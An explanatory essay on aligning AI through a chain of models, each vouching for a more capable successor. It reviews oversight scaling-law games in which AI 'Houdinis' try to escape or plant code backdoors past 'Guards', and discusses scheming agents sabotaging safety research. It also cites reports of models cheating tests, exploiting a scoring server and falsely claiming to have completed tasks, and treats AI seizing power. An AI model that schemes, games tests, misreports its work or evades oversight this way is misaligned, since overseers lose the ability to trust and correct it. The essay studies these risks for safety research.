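Leike and Carlsmith want an AI system to do alignment research, but somebody has to align that system first. If people can't, they seem to need another AI system, which somebody would also have to align. The usual answer to this regress is a chain that starts with people vouching for a system weak enough for them to check. That system helps them vouch for a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, until the chain reaches systems that no person could check alone.

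### Where the chain starts

In *Chaining God*, Stuart Armstrong (2008) asked the readers of a mailing list to comment on an early version of this idea, which he had written up the year before. He assumed that AI systems would improve themselves until they were far beyond anything people can imagine. People could not examine the most advanced system to decide whether to trust it, but they could understand the first one, which would check the second, which would check the third, and so on. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described this as reducing the hard problem of making AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". Progress would be slow, because each system could be only as advanced as its predecessor could understand. He particularly wanted suggestions for his paper's section on the ways it could be wrong.

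*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a modern version of the chain before criticising it. In this version, many copies of a model called Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning a more capable model, Agent 1. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, whose copies join the research on Agent 2. People hand over more of the work at each step. The capability gap between successive agents has to stay small so that each one is able to align the next.

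The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming. People have to establish this without the chain's help, because a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on every later model. Occasional cheating on tests does not count as scheming under the definition that Bowkis and colleagues use, so Anthropic's research agents could meet the condition even though they exploited the scoring server. Current models are also fairly easy to catch, since they often write down what they intend or deceive people in obvious ways, but a model able to do first-rate alignment research might hide its intentions better.

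The later steps depend on research that Agent 1 will do on Agent 2. The assessment must therefore estimate whether people will be able to judge that research, as well as whether Agent 1 is scheming, because even an honest agent can be wrong about its successor.

### Ten steps

Suppose that a chain has ten steps and that each succeeds with a probability of 0.95, whatever happens at the others. The probability that all ten succeed is

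$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or about 60%. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Both figures take a trustworthy Agent 0 for granted. If people are only 90% sure of Agent 0, the 60% falls to 54%.

If the failures are linked, the result can rise or fall. If all ten steps depend on one assumption, such as that a particular test detects scheming, they may all succeed or all fail. The chain then succeeds 95% of the time, because it faces only one risk. This kind of link helps a chain because every step must succeed, but it harms a group of checkers, which needs only one member to notice the fault.

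But each step of the chain has its own group of checkers, and the chain becomes less reliable if the checkers within a group tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that every new agent starts with a serious fault, and that three tests each miss 37% of such faults. If the tests miss faults independently, all three miss the same fault about 5% of the time, which gives the 0.95 chance of success per step used in the calculation. If they all miss the same faults, each step fails 37% of the time and the ten-step chain almost never succeeds. A developer who knew only how often each test fails could not tell these two chains apart.

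| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step fails 5% of the time, independently | 60% |
| Each fails 5% of the time, and all fail together | 95% |
| Each step has three tests that all miss the same 37% of faults | 1% |
| Each fails 5% of the time, but people notice half the failures and repeat the step | 77% |

The last row shows how much it helps to find a failure before deploying the new agent. People who can notice most failures and try again don't need every step to work the first time.

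A smaller capability gap should make each step safer, but it also requires more steps. If developers replace ten steps with twenty, each with half the risk, the chain is still only about 60% likely to succeed. If each of the twenty has a quarter of the old risk, the figure rises to 78%. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the gap does.

### Estimating the odds of a step

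The 0.95 was an assumption. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the real probabilities by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it.

The researchers measured skill in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

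$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. A Guard would need a lead of about 510 points to win 95% of its games.

The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then calculated how much each extra point of general ability improved a model's play in each role.

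In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, where a Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, Houdinis gained more. However, the more capable Houdinis were just more likely to write backdoors that worked, and did not hide them any better.

Engels and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how well a chain would do if each Guard oversaw a somewhat stronger Houdini, which then became the next Guard. They multiplied the chances of success at each step, as in the ten-step example, and looked for the best number of steps.

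One of their illustrative cases shows why the best number can be small. The final system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill in either role. The game favours the Guard by 200 points when both sides have equal general ability.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
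| 1 | −300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | −50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | +33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | +75 points | 61% | 14% |

Two steps work better than one or three. Narrowing the gap in ability between the Guard and the Houdini can't remove the risk, because in this game the Guard loses 24% of the time even when the two are equally able. A long chain would need games that favour the Guard much more heavily. If the game favours the Houdini, a single step appears to be best.

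The next table gives the results for the four real games when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first Guard, assuming developers choose the best number of steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
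| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge choosing at random would be right half the time in Debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's much better result is therefore not evidence that a chain of debates would work well. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to be designed so that core damage occurs less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

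These success rates are only rough estimates. The models played only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that steps do not affect each other. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and a scheming system might be more persistent or more careful. But many of the backdoors were obvious to people, so a Guard with human help might have caught more of them. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the escape succeeded, which is weak evidence of whether a real one would. The study supports the modest conclusion that nobody has yet shown a step reliable enough to repeat ten times.

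Engels and colleagues also point out that the time between generations of AI matters. If each new generation brings a 5% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 generations. That takes three and a half years if a new generation arrives every three months, and 28 years if one arrives every two years. A slower pace would give people more time to find better methods before the next generation, though it would not by itself make any single step safer.

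### How a chain can fail when no system is scheming

An agent working against its overseer is the obvious threat to a chain, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no agent in it had hidden objectives. They worry that agents and people could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned system that it believes is safe. They set aside the cases where agents sabotage the research, or where the research finds no solution and everyone knows it.

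Their argument depends on the kind of work that goes into an assessment. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can check the result and will agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, meaning that nobody can state exactly what makes an answer good. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. The problem is what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed".

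One such task is deciding what a test shows about alignment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions or how a weaker model behaves, and judge what the results mean for the powerful system. Another task is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate, and a third is choosing which lines of research to pursue.

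Even work that looks crisp contains such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, which situations to set up and how to interpret what the model does. Early in the chain, people would make most of the important judgements. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment, as people invented the measure called "performance gap recovered", and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. A flaw in one of the agents' measures would affect all the research that used it.

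Human scientists make systematic errors too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing its claims at little risk. In alignment, deploying a dangerous system may be what exposes the mistake. The 77% in the earlier table may be out of reach because it requires people to notice failures before they matter, and Bowkis and colleagues describe failures that people don't notice.

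### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

If human research also contains undetected errors, critics of the chain have to explain why AI research would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons.

First, training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are harder to find. People also want their colleagues' approval, but their brains haven't been adjusted millions of times to get it, as an AI system is during training.

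Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not make and so would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who notices this can easily fix it. Other leaks would be harder to find, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

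Another reason is that agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of human researchers. Goel and colleagues found that even models from different companies make similar mistakes, which makes this more plausible.

The volume of research adds to the difficulty. If an assessment draws on a thousand AI-written papers, reviewers could miss connections between them, and they will miss more under pressure to read quickly. Aligning a superintelligence may also depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

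Current models sometimes cheat on tasks or falsely claim to have completed them. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models on impossible programming tasks, where an honest agent would report that it could not do the task. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

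These figures don't show how often agents make errors in alignment research. The companies could count the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. A developer that asks an agent to prove its successor is safe doesn't know whether a proof exists, so it can't catch a false claim the same way. According to Bowkis and colleagues, cheating and false claims seem to become more common as tasks get harder, which is worrying because these agents will have to work on some of the hardest questions in the field.

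### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment could be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent 0 writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But they may all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be worthless.

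Suppose that people initially think Agent 1 is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent results would multiply the odds that it is not scheming by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming would fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is

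$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%, a hundred times higher than the first estimate. Another ninety papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it. People who did not know about the assumption would see a hundred sound papers and become more and more confident.

Papers are linked because the agents that write them share weights and training, the people who review them share biases, and the field shares methods. Some links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others appear in a group of papers but not in any pair of them. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent 1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it could not would become unreliable at the same time.

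A developer could simplify the links by relying on fewer papers. But if an agent chooses which papers matter most, people have to trust its choice.

This argument would apply to human researchers too, since ten people can share a wrong theory as easily as ten agents can. It is strongest as a warning against measuring safety by the amount of AI research. The paper does not estimate how often a chain would fail this way, and it reports no experiments on such a chain.

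### Possible repairs

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably, and find problems with both. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. An agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But it would learn only what existing tests measure, and if those don't measure honesty, its new ones might not either. People could not easily check whether the skill had carried over, because they would have to judge the agent's work on the hard task itself.

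The other is scalable oversight, including debate, which Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, helped invent. Debate suits a proof, because one bad step invalidates it. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that may depend on each other, and a judge could be right about each one and still combine them wrongly. Some of the smaller questions would also be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a weak model shows about a strong one. Breaking up the assessment would still help if people could judge the parts better than the whole.

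Most of the paper's proposals for further work are experiments that researchers could run now. They could give non-experts a task that experts can judge, and measure which kinds of AI help bring the non-experts closest to the right answer. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them.

They could also have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and score those papers by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read the whole case for a model's safety. The new papers would probably repeat any mistake the originals shared, since they are scored on agreement with the originals, but a reader might find the mistake more easily in a few papers than in a thousand.

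### The objection that the aligner must already be aligned

Some critics think the chain is the wrong kind of plan, even with better tests and assessments. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared using one AI system to oversee another to asking Godzilla, the film monster, to protect Tokyo from a bigger Godzilla. He argued that the mayor of Tokyo should refuse even if the plan's designers have an answer to every problem she can think of, because something unexpected always goes wrong and she might then have two monsters in the city.

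Wentworth thinks people can't recover when a plan that relies on AI oversight goes wrong. They use an AI overseer because they can't find the problems themselves, so they can't notice when the overseer misses one. The same applies to a system that helps build its successor. If people had a better way to detect misalignment in the successor, they would already have used it on the first system.

Some readers replied that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Storage companies keep several copies of each file so that software can restore it when a disk fails, and some computer memory corrects its own errors. But engineers have a mathematical theory of which errors such a system can correct, and they can usually rely on disks to fail at random. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI systems, and a scheming system would fail where its overseers were not looking.

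Others thought the comparison left out the chain of gradually stronger systems. The mayor could begin with an ordinary police officer, who trains a slightly stronger one, and so on. At some point, an honest officer might warn her that the next one would be a monster and that he did not know how to prevent it. But a plan that relies on a hundred officers could also fail at any of a hundred points, which is the same problem as in the ten-step calculation.

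In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against directing AI to solve the alignment problem for us. They say that an AI system of merely human ability could not solve it, and would admit this if it were honest. A system that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's greatest geniuses, and they argue that nobody should build or trust such a system until the problem has been solved.

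### The reply that early systems can be checked

Leike answers that people only have to align the next generation of models, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and can leave the generation after that to people with better tools. He told 80,000 Hours that he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

Carlsmith denies that the plan is circular. Building an AI system that automates physics would not first require much new physics, and he thinks the same may be true of alignment research. The first automated researcher's work should also be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's, and people could still usefully review it after the system surpassed them.

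He also thinks people can judge a piece of work partly by how it came about. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would not be evidence, because a superintelligence could easily invent it. A manager who can find her employee's accidental bugs but not deliberate ones can still rely on his code if she has good reason to believe he isn't hiding any. So if people could establish that an agent was honestly trying to help, they could trust work they couldn't fully check.

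One way to get such evidence is to test how well training on easier problems carries over to harder ones. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that an agent trained on level 2 will do well on level 3. Bowkis and colleagues would object that this is weaker than a direct check, because the jump from level 2 to level 3 might differ from the jump from level 1 to level 2. But the test still provides some evidence, and researchers can repeat it in many subjects.

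The method fails if the agent is scheming, because it could behave well at every level that people can check. Carlsmith sees three possibilities: scheming might not arise in the first systems capable of the work, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get useful research even from a scheming system. He finds the last option "quite scary", because people would have to judge the research almost entirely on its merits, and the system might still withhold its best ideas.

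### What each side must assume

Leike and Carlsmith rely on there being a period when AI systems are good enough to do valuable alignment research and people can still tell whether to trust them. Carlsmith argues that an AI system able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research at the level of top experts. Somebody will therefore probably have a system capable of the research before anyone loses control, but people would still have to get honest work out of it.

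Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that period to be either missing, because systems start scheming before they become good researchers, or useless, because the problem requires insights beyond any number of human-level researchers. The second claim is strong, because developers could run thousands of copies for years of human-equivalent work, and together those copies might do what no single expert could. But the copies might share the same blind spots, and some problems may depend on one idea that none of them would have.

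The two sides also disagree about whether trust carries over from one generation to the next. Defenders of the chain expect an agent that reliably follows instructions on a one-year research project to do so on a slightly longer one. They also argue that the labour available for oversight grows as the systems become more capable, since several agents that can each handle a one-year project could together assess a two-year one. On this view, a partly aligned agent can help build a better-aligned successor, and small early faults shrink as the chain goes on.

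Critics expect each level of ability to bring new kinds of failure. An overseer that has learned to catch invented facts may be no better at catching flattery. Software companies have fixed security holes for decades without running out of them, partly because each new feature brings more. At some point, too, an agent will be able to seize power for the first time. Even if that takes only a small gain in ability, it could greatly increase the temptation to misbehave, and the agent's earlier good behaviour may only show that it had no opportunity to do otherwise.

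However, the chain can be worth starting even if it ends early. If Agent 3 is honest and finds that it can't vouch for Agent 4, people will learn this while they can still act on it. That would help only if the developer was then willing to stop.
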